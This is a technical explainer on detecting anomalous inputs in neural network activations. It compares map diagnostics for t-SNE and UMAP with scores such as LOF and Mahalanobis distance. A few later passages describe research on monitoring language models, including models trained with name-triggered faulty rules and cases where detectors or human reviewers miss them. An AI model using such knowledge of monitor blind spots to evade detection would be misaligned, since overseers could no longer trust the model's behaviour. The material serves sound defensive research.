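An area under the ROC curve of 0.75 is clearly better than guessing, but too low for efficient screening. If a cluster contained 1,000 ordinary images and 10 textures, someone would have to open about 175 images to find 5 of the textures.

The support vector machine did worse than guessing, meaning it usually rated the textures as more typical than the ordinary images. The training data may explain this. Liu and colleagues fitted both rival detectors to the same 3,000 images they tested them on, and 1,000 of those were textures. A method that learns what is normal will do badly if a third of its examples are anomalies. Before fitting, they also used PCA to reduce the vectors from 512 numbers to 50, which may have removed useful information.

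Liu and colleagues chose this set-up because the perturbation score has no separate training step. The comparison is fair for someone who has only an unlabelled mixture of images. But people who study a network often have some of its training images and could fit a detector to those alone.

Liu and colleagues also didn't test some strong and simple alternatives, such as the distance to the nearest ordinary activation vectors. Another alternative is the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities, which measures how uncertain the classifier is and takes almost no extra computation. They found correlations of 0.49 to 0.64 between this entropy and the perturbation score, but they don't report how well entropy alone would have identified the textures.

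The result shows that instability on the map carries information about unusual inputs, but a detector built from the activations might do as well as the perturbation score or better. The score's lead of 0.05 over kernel PCA comes from three clusters on one map.

### The cost of scoring every point

Computing the exact perturbation score took 35.2 seconds per point for a map of 5,000 images on a MacBook Air, so scoring the whole map would take about two days. Most of the time is spent recalculating the affinities after every shift, because t-SNE has to find a new width for each point.

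Liu and colleagues reduced the time to 7.1 seconds per point by reusing the first PCA and keeping the old widths for all points except the one that moves. The scores were almost the same. They then calculated scores only for points at the edges of clusters on the map, where high scores are most common. This cut the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes for the whole map.

This last shortcut is risky for anomaly screening because it skips any anomaly that the map places deep inside a cluster. UMAP seems to place anomalies there more often than t-SNE does.

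Scoring every point takes much longer on larger maps, because the time per point grows in proportion to the number of points. For the 131,072 LLaMa vectors that Ning and colleagues collected at one layer, even the fastest version would take about 19 days on the same computer. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring only a subset of the points, which is sensible for checking an input that already looks suspicious but not for finding suspicious inputs in the first place.

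### Singularity scores: how firmly is a point held?

Liu and colleagues' second diagnostic, the singularity score, measures how sensitive a point's position is to an extremely small shift of the input rather than a moderate one. The score depends on the shape of the loss around the point's current position. A loss that rises steeply in every direction holds the point in place, but if the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change in the input can move the point a long way.

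The Hessian matrix describes this shape. For a point on a flat map, it is a two-by-two table of second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the loss changes as the point moves. Its two eigenvalues are the curvatures along the steepest and flattest directions. The singularity score of point *i* is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H_i)}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$ is the smaller eigenvalue. Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 0.1. The same small force would move the point 0.25 units in the steep direction and 10 units in the flat one, and the score would be 10.

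This score is much cheaper, since it needs no new map positions. Liu and colleagues calculated it for all 5,000 images in 15.9 seconds.

Liu and colleagues use the score mainly to detect fragments. At a low perplexity, high scores are scattered randomly across the map. As the perplexity rises, high scores become rarer and remain mostly at the edges of clusters. To choose a perplexity, they average the highest 5% of the scores at each value and pick one near the point where this average stops falling quickly.

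If a map shows a small cluster, many scattered high scores are a reason to suspect that the cluster is a fragment of a larger one. But a low score doesn't rule out a hidden anomaly. An outlier may have a stable position at the edge of the wrong cluster, and the loss has no term for the outlier's true distance.

Choosing the perplexity this way can also distort rare groups. For 25,806 cells from mouse mammary glands, the method selected a perplexity of 175, which forces cells in any group of 175 or fewer to have some affinity with cells outside it. Liu and colleagues checked their choices with the median over all cells of a neighbourhood score based on the nearest fifth of the data, here about 5,000 cells, so the result contains almost no information about a group of ten.

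### Is the neighbourhood better than chance?

Liu and colleagues also describe three older diagnostics, EMBEDR, scDEED and DynamicViz. EMBEDR uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each point's affinities in the original space with its affinities on the map. It then runs a permutation test, shuffling the data to find how good a match could arise by chance. Each point gets a p-value, the probability of a match at least as good arising by chance, so a low p-value indicates a reliable position.

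Many absorbed outliers should pass this comparison, because their extra distance has already cancelled out in t-SNE's affinities. If the map places an outlier near the neighbours that account for most of its affinity, the two sets match well and the p-value is low.

scDEED also tests each point against chance but uses distances. It calculates the correlation between a point's distances to its nearest neighbours in the original space and on the map. Suppose an outlier is 200, 201 and 203 units from its three nearest neighbours, and the map shows these distances as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The correlation is a perfect 1, because multiplying all the distances by a constant, or adding one to them, doesn't change it. The map has hidden the outlier, and scDEED would still rate its position as reliable. A comparison of distances must therefore keep their size, as the ratio described earlier does.

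DynamicViz tests how stable a map is. It creates many new datasets by bootstrapping, which means picking inputs from the original dataset at random and allowing repeats. It then maps each new dataset and measures how much every point's distances to its neighbours vary between the maps. Low variance indicates that a point's position is reliable.

If t-SNE wrongly pulls the outlier to the edge of the same cluster on every map, DynamicViz will rate this position as stable because it varies little. Bootstrapping also changes how isolated the outlier is. Any given input is missing from about 37% of the new datasets and appears at least twice in about 26%. When it appears more than once, its nearest neighbour is an exact copy that doesn't exist in the real data. With enough copies, it could form a small cluster of its own.

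### Rebuilding the activations from the map

A newer diagnostic measures how much of an activation vector can be recovered from its position on the map. *MEDAL* (Chang, Zikry and Allen, 2026) does this with an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder compresses each input vector to a few numbers and a decoder is trained to rebuild the vector from them.

A normal autoencoder is free to choose the compressed numbers. MEDAL forces them to match the point's coordinates on an existing map, which may come from t-SNE, UMAP or any other method. With *e* for the encoder, *d* for the decoder and $z_i$ for the position of input $x_i$ on the map, training minimises

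$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - d(e(x_i))\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_d}{n}\sum_i \|e(x_i) - z_i\|^2$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vectors, and the second is the error in matching the map. The weight $\lambda_d$ has to be large enough to make the second error almost zero. Otherwise a poor reconstruction could be due to the encoder instead of the map, so Chang and colleagues discard any run that doesn't match the map closely.

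Each input's reconstruction error is its diagnostic score. This should work better on absorbed outliers than comparing ranks. Suppose an outlier's activations are 200 units from those of the ordinary inputs around it on the map, whose activations are about 10 units apart. The decoder receives almost the same map coordinates for all of them, so it will probably reconstruct the outlier as an ordinary input. The outlier's squared error would then be about 40,000, compared with about 50 for its neighbours.

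A flexible decoder could memorise the outlier and rebuild it correctly from a tiny difference in coordinates. Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by also measuring the error on inputs held out of training. The encoder can place these inputs on the map, which t-SNE can't do by itself.

The error would still not reveal an input that is extreme in only one minor direction. If ordinary inputs are 100 units apart and the map preserves little of their variation, the typical squared error can reach about 5,000. An anomaly 3 units out in some other direction adds only 9 to that error.

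Among images of handwritten digits, those with high errors tended to be ambiguous, unusual or badly written. Chang and colleagues also mapped about 25,000 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. Errors were highest in a few specialised types, including stinging cells and male germ cells, and the same types stood out at different perplexities. In 23,822 mouse brain cells, errors were higher for the small groups of non-neuronal cells than for the main types of neuron.

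This fits the idea that maps represent small groups less accurately, but there are other explanations. The decoder is trained on few examples of a rare type, so it may not learn to reconstruct them well even if the map places them correctly. Some cell types may also vary more than others. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the error depends on the autoencoder as well as the map.

They also trained MEDAL on retina cells from one macaque, then gave it new cells from that animal and from a second one. The second animal's cells appeared in a displaced region of the map and had higher errors, although MEDAL was given no information about which animal each cell came from. This is similar to finding out-of-distribution inputs in a network's activations, but a large group of cells that differ together is easier to notice than one strange input.

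Chang and colleagues recommend choosing a map's settings by the average error on held-out inputs. For the Hydra cells, this led to a perplexity of 499. As with trustworthiness, averaging is a problem because a few cells of a rare type contribute little to the result. At that perplexity, a group of 100 similar cells would have to share most of its affinity with cells outside the group if those cells were about as close as the group's own members.

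### Who compared the diagnostics?

The published comparisons come from groups that developed one of the diagnostics, and each group found its own method better. Liu and colleagues tested their perturbation score on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which t-SNE tore into two pieces. The score was high exactly along the tear. EMBEDR and scDEED marked most of the points as unreliable, and DynamicViz marked both the tear and the two ends of the sheet.

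This test suits the perturbation score, which Liu and colleagues designed to find places where a small change in the input causes a large jump on the map. EMBEDR and scDEED instead measure how well the map preserves each neighbourhood, so they could be right to flag points far from the tear if the map had distorted those neighbourhoods too.

When Chang and colleagues compared methods on the Hydra cells, the high scores from MEDAL were concentrated in recognisable cell types. The high scores from EMBEDR, scDEED and Liu and colleagues' software were more spread out, which Chang and colleagues consider harder to interpret. But an easily interpreted pattern isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody knows the correct score for each cell.

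MEDAL was also the fastest in their test, taking about 43 minutes, compared with 63 for Liu and colleagues' software, 110 for EMBEDR and 351 for scDEED. These times are for trying a range of perplexities, so they aren't comparable with the seconds per point that Liu and colleagues report.

Independent tests would help, but a review of 133 papers on unreliable maps found that many propose new mapping methods while few evaluate or interpret them (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*). Of the tests described here, only the texture-photograph test measured how well a diagnostic finds known anomalies in a network's activations. Those anomalies made up a third of the data, so the test shows little about how the diagnostics would perform on rare ones.

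## How can anomalies be found without trusting the map?

The safest approach is to give every activation vector an anomaly score in the original space before looking at where the high scorers are on a map. No single standard score finds all five kinds of unusual input, so a search needs several. In tests on real networks, these scores also miss many anomalies.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

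The simplest score is the distance from a vector to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. An isolated outlier scores high because even its nearest neighbours are far away. This score keeps the distance that t-SNE and UMAP remove, so an outlier 200 units from its neighbours scores ten times as high as one 20 units away.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of 17 detectors on networks that predict material properties, uses a close variant. The variant rescales every vector to length 1, then averages the distances to the 20 or 50 nearest training vectors.

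The choice of *k* determines which rare groups the score can find. In a group of eight similar inputs, each has seven close neighbours, so they all look ordinary with *k* = 5. With *k* = 20, the 20th neighbour has to come from outside the group, so the score can find them. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises neighbour-based detectors for relying on a fixed *k* and ignoring the global structure of the data.

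An input near the average gets an unusually low score. In the earlier example, such an input is 10 units from every ordinary vector, while ordinary vectors are about 14 units from each other. Checking only the highest-scoring inputs would miss it, so the lowest-scoring ones are worth checking too.

### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF), which UMAP's developers used to search for strange digits, is a ratio of densities. With $s_k(j)$ for the distance from *j* to its own *k*-th neighbour, and $N_k(i)$ for the *k* nearest neighbours of *i*, the calculation is

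$$r_k(i,j) = \max\{s_k(j),\, D_{ij}\}, \qquad \text{lrd}_k(i) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} r_k(i,j)}$$

$$\text{LOF}_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(j)}{\text{lrd}_k(i)}$$

The first line turns distances into a density, the local reachability density (lrd). The second divides the neighbours' densities by the vector's own to give a score, which is near 1 for an ordinary vector.

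Local outlier factor (LOF) helps when clusters differ in density. Suppose neighbours are 10 units apart in one cluster and 1 unit apart in another. A vector 5 units from the tight cluster is closer to its neighbours than any vector in the loose cluster is to its own, yet its LOF is about 5 because it is about five times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other.

Like the other score, LOF has difficulty with groups of anomalies, and *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) warns that it treats dense ones as normal. LOF also rates an input at the average as ordinary, giving it a score of about 1.01 with the distances of 10 and 14 and *k* = 20.

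### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the average, relative to the usual variation in each direction. Its squared form is

$$M(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, *M* is the sum of each number's squared deviation divided by its variance.

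This makes it the best of the three scores for an input that is extreme in one minor direction. If the usual variation in that direction is 0.1, an input 3 units out adds 30², or 900, to *M*. With 4,096 numbers that follow bell curves, *M* is about 4,096 for ordinary vectors and typically varies by about 90, so an increase of 900 is easy to see. Being 3 units out hardly changes the input's distance to other inputs.

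*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest signs of misbehaviour appear here. Its method measures how a language model's vector changes from one layer to the next, and divides each dimension by its standard deviation. This ignores how the dimensions vary together, but it avoids estimating a full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions.

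Anomalies can be harder to detect if they are included in the data used to estimate Σ. If a fraction *f* of the vectors lie far out in the same direction, they increase the variance in that direction, which can then add at most (1 − *f*)/*f* to their *M*. The limit is 249 if 20 of 5,000 vectors are anomalous, but only 19 if 250 of 5,000 are. Estimating μ and Σ from inputs known to be ordinary avoids this problem.

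An input between clusters may be closer to the overall average than any ordinary input. For classifiers, researchers therefore usually compute *M* from each class's average, using a shared Σ, and keep the smallest value. The table compares the three scores.

| Kind of unusual input | Distance to *k*-th neighbour | LOF | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated outlier | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
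| Rare group | Finds groups of up to *k* inputs | Finds groups of up to *k* inputs, less clearly | Finds it if it had little influence on Σ |
| Between clusters | Finds it only if the gap is wide | Finds it only if the gap is wide | Misses it with one average, may find it with one per class |
| Near the average | Misses it, unusually low score | Misses it, score about 1 | Misses it, score near 0 |
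| Extreme in one minor direction | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

### Results on real activations

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested detectors on the vectors just before the output layer of 44 ImageNet classifiers, using five sets of out-of-distribution images. They set each threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed, then measured what share of out-of-distribution images also passed. On average, 48.9% passed a nearest-neighbour detector, 42.5% passed a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, and 52.7% passed a baseline that uses only the classifier's highest class probability.

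Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered the average share of anomalies missed to 34.9%, the lowest of all the methods tested. At that rate, a search through 5,000 inputs with 20 anomalies would find about 13 of them, along with 249 false alarms.

Rescaling helped because the plain score depended heavily on vector length, so images with short vectors, including synthetic ones of a single colour, were scored as ordinary. On three models, the plain score did badly on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, while the rescaled score did badly on none. However, rescaling can't reveal an input that is unusual only in its length. In *MOOD*, a detector based on length alone did no better than guessing.

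*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fitted detectors only to safe language-model inputs and tested whether they flagged unsafe ones. Across six models, the Mahalanobis distance had an area under the ROC curve between 0.756 and 0.914.

Their own methods first pass each vector through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. One method then groups the safe inputs into clusters and measures a new input's distance to the nearest cluster centre, using only the features that are most often active. The better of the two methods beat the Mahalanobis distance on every model, but by only 0.003 on two models and at most 0.076. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993, so labels are worth using when they exist.

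Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) set a harder test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They gave the detectors only easy prompts of the first kind, then tested whether the detectors could flag answers that used the faulty rule on difficult questions.

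| Model | LOF, average area | Mahalanobis, average area |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.741 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the average over all detectors was about 0.9 or higher for arithmetic but close to 0.5 for judging sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both of those tasks. LOF and Mahalanobis scores also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers (correlation 0.97), so using both adds little protection against an anomaly that barely changes the activations.

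Detection also depends on whether an anomaly resembles the region of the image that the model should examine. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) added ink marks to images. When the marks looked similar to that region, the nearest-neighbour area was 0.84 and the Mahalanobis area was 0.80, but these fell to 0.62 and 0.52 for dissimilar marks. With colour charts the drop was smaller, and the Mahalanobis area barely changed.

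Filtering a detector's results with a map can remove the anomalies that the map hides. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) describes a search for strange galaxies among 365,513 activation vectors. Its LOF setting flags 10% of them, or about 36,600, but the search keeps only those that are also in the outer 2% of a UMAP map, which leaves 1,681. About 730 would remain if the map and LOF were unrelated, so the map did reflect some of what LOF measured. However, the filter removed about 95% of the flagged galaxies, including any outliers that UMAP had placed inside a cluster. The paper calls the result an exploratory list that depends on the settings.

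### What PCA leaves out

PCA doesn't pull outliers towards other points, but an outlier in a direction the map doesn't show will only stand out if it is far enough from the average to change the axes. A single vector at distance *s* from the average of *n* vectors adds variance of about $s^2/n$ in its own direction. With 5,000 vectors and a variance of 3 along the second axis, it has to be about 122 units away for its direction to replace that axis. If it is closer, it may appear in the middle of the map.

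Beyond that distance, the outlier stretches the map so much that the ordinary vectors, with a standard deviation of 1.7 along that axis, take up less than a tenth of the width. Removing the outlier and redrawing the map fixes this, but it doesn't reveal outliers that neither axis captures.

For those, it helps to measure what the map leaves out. Rainer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Opening the black-box of Neighbor Embedding with Hotelling's T² statistic and Q-residuals*, use the Q-residual, the squared distance between a vector and its PCA reconstruction:

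$$Q_i = \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the closest vector to $x_i$ that the chosen PCA axes can represent. In one UMAP map coloured by the Q-residual, a single point stood out as a possible outlier. The Q-residual still misses an input that is extreme in only one minor direction, because it doesn't divide by the usual variation in that direction.

### Density and global structure

Two variants of t-SNE and UMAP, den-SNE and densMAP, add a term to the loss that rewards a map for showing density. They give each point a local radius, which is the average squared distance to its neighbours, weighted by affinity:

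$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j p_{ij} D_{ij}^2}{\sum_j p_{ij}}, \qquad C_{\text{new}} = C - \lambda \,\text{corr}(\log R,\, \log \hat{R})$$

Here *C* is the usual loss, $\hat{R}$ is the same radius calculated on the map, and λ sets the strength of the new term. An outlier 200 units from its neighbours has a radius 400 times that of a point whose neighbours are 10 units away. Drawing the outlier against a cluster now lowers the correlation, so the new term should push it outwards. The correlation doesn't require the two radii to be equal, so the gap on the map still wouldn't show the true distance. densMAP did better than UMAP in the example from Jeon and colleagues, but that example doesn't test isolated outliers.

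TriMap passed a direct test with the shifted digit 8, and its formula suggests why. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* explains that TriMap weights the statement "*i* is closer to *j* than to *k*" by the affinity between *i* and *j* divided by the affinity between *i* and *k*. If *k* is a distant outlier, the second affinity is tiny, so the weight is very large. TriMap then divides all weights by the largest and adds 0.001, so statements about the outlier can count up to a thousand times as much as ordinary ones.

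We can infer little about rare groups from this. In Islam and Fleischer's comparison, which favoured UMAP, both TriMap and PaCMAP scattered the X-rays that had artefacts. PaCMAP is mainly designed to improve global structure by also attracting some pairs of points at moderate distances, which does nothing in particular to keep an isolated outlier separate.

UMATO also aims to preserve global structure. It arranges a set of well-connected points first and adds the rest around them. The original version puts each isolated point beside its nearest neighbour already on the map, without optimising its position. So a method can arrange the clusters better and still hide every isolated outlier.

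### Intrinsic t-SNE and TopoAct

Schubert and Gertz designed intrinsic t-SNE in 2017 with outliers in mind. It adjusts distances for the number of directions in which the data really varies around each point. It also changes how t-SNE combines the two shares of a pair, replacing their average with a geometric mean:

$$p_{ij} \propto \sqrt{p_{j|i}\; p_{i|j}}$$

Suppose an outlier gives a neighbour a share of 0.71 and receives 0.000001 in return. The average is about 0.36, but the geometric mean is only about 0.0008. Using the geometric mean removes most of the pull towards the cluster, so repulsion can keep the outlier apart. The size of the gap on the map still wouldn't show how far away the outlier was in the original activations. There seems to be no published test of this method on neural network activations.

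TopoAct draws a graph of clusters, which avoids the problem of placing individual points. Rathore and colleagues group the activation vectors by length into overlapping intervals, then run DBSCAN on each group in the original space. Every cluster becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if they share vectors.

A rare group can appear as a small node if it has enough members for DBSCAN to count it as a cluster. An isolated outlier belongs to no cluster, so it has no node, but the user can list such points separately. Rathore and colleagues present anomaly detection as a possible use of TopoAct, but their demonstrations concern branches and loops in the data.

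### A worked example with 5,000 vectors

Suppose a layer produces a vector of 512 numbers for each input, and 20 of 5,000 inputs are anomalous. The vectors for the ordinary inputs form ten clusters of equal size. Each of these vectors is about 10 units from the overall average, 12 from others in its own cluster and 14 from those in other clusters.

The search starts with three scores for each input, all computed in the original space. The first is the distance to the input's 20th nearest neighbour, and the second is *M*. The third, which is for finding inputs between clusters, is the distance to the nearest k-means centre divided by the distance to the second nearest. The table gives rough values that ignore random variation.

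| Input | Number | Distance to 20th neighbour | *M* | Centre ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,980 | 12 | 512 | 0.75 |
| Isolated, each 20 units out in its own direction | 6 | 23 | 2,000 | 0.95 |
| Similar group, 20 units out together | 8 | 23 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Between two clusters | 3 | 12.6 | 510 | 1 |
| At the average | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| At 30 times the usual variation in one minor direction | 2 | 12 | 1,300 | 0.75 |

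Flagging the 50 inputs with the highest value of each score and the 10 with the lowest *M* selects at most 160 inputs, about 3% of the data. In this example, they include all 20 anomalies, but real scores overlap much more, as the results on image classifiers show.

The next step is to plant a few known anomalies at a time and see which ones the scores detect. Moving an ordinary vector 5 units in a random direction raises its distance to the 20th neighbour only from 12 to 13, which is easy to miss. The same move raises *M* by about 130, four times its usual variation, so *M* is the more sensitive score here. Running corrupted or irrelevant inputs through the network is a better test, because an artificially moved vector may land where no real input would.

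Planted anomalies also help to show whether a map hid the anomalies or they were already hard to detect in the original data. *A Peer-Relative Representation Learning Framework for Energy Inefficiency Identification* (2026) planted inefficient sites among 5,000 mobile-network sites, and they remained mixed with the others on PCA, UMAP and t-SNE maps. But a standard detector did little better than guessing on the original measurements, with an area under the curve of 0.569, so the maps may not have caused the mixing.

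It makes sense to draw maps only at this stage: a PCA map, t-SNE maps at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, and two UMAP maps with different random draws. The flagged points should be drawn on top in a strong colour. In this example the isolated outliers wouldn't stand out on the PCA map, because its axes follow the differences between clusters, which have a variance of about 3, while each outlier adds only 20²/5,000, or 0.08. t-SNE would probably draw them at the edges of clusters. The maps should also be redrawn without the input at the average, to see whether the clusters become clearer.

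The next step is to check how far each point is from its map neighbours in the original space. The isolated outliers are about 23 units from their map neighbours in that space, nearly twice the usual 12, so their positions on the map are misleading. Small islands need the same check to distinguish real rare groups from fragments.

Finally, someone reads the flagged inputs next to their nearest neighbours in the original space. Mixing the flagged inputs with an equal number of random ones, without marking which are which, guards against the reader judging an input strange because they expect it to be. A heatmap of the activations, as in *ChannelExplorer*, can help explain what made an input unusual.

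### What the procedure still misses

All three scores can miss a group of 60 similar anomalies. Every member has 20 close neighbours within the group, k-means may give the group its own centre, and the group inflates the variance that *M* divides by. Such a group has a good chance of forming its own cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP map, so small clusters are worth checking even when they contain no flagged points.

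A score computed from one layer cannot find an anomaly that leaves no trace in that layer. Repeating the search at other layers helps, and so does scoring individual tokens instead of an average over the passage. Testing the search with planted anomalies measures its sensitivity only to the kinds that were planted.

The last step, inspecting the flagged inputs, can also fail. In Johnston and colleagues' models, an ordinary name in the prompt triggered a faulty rule. A person who read such a prompt would see a normal question and might dismiss a correct detection as a false alarm.
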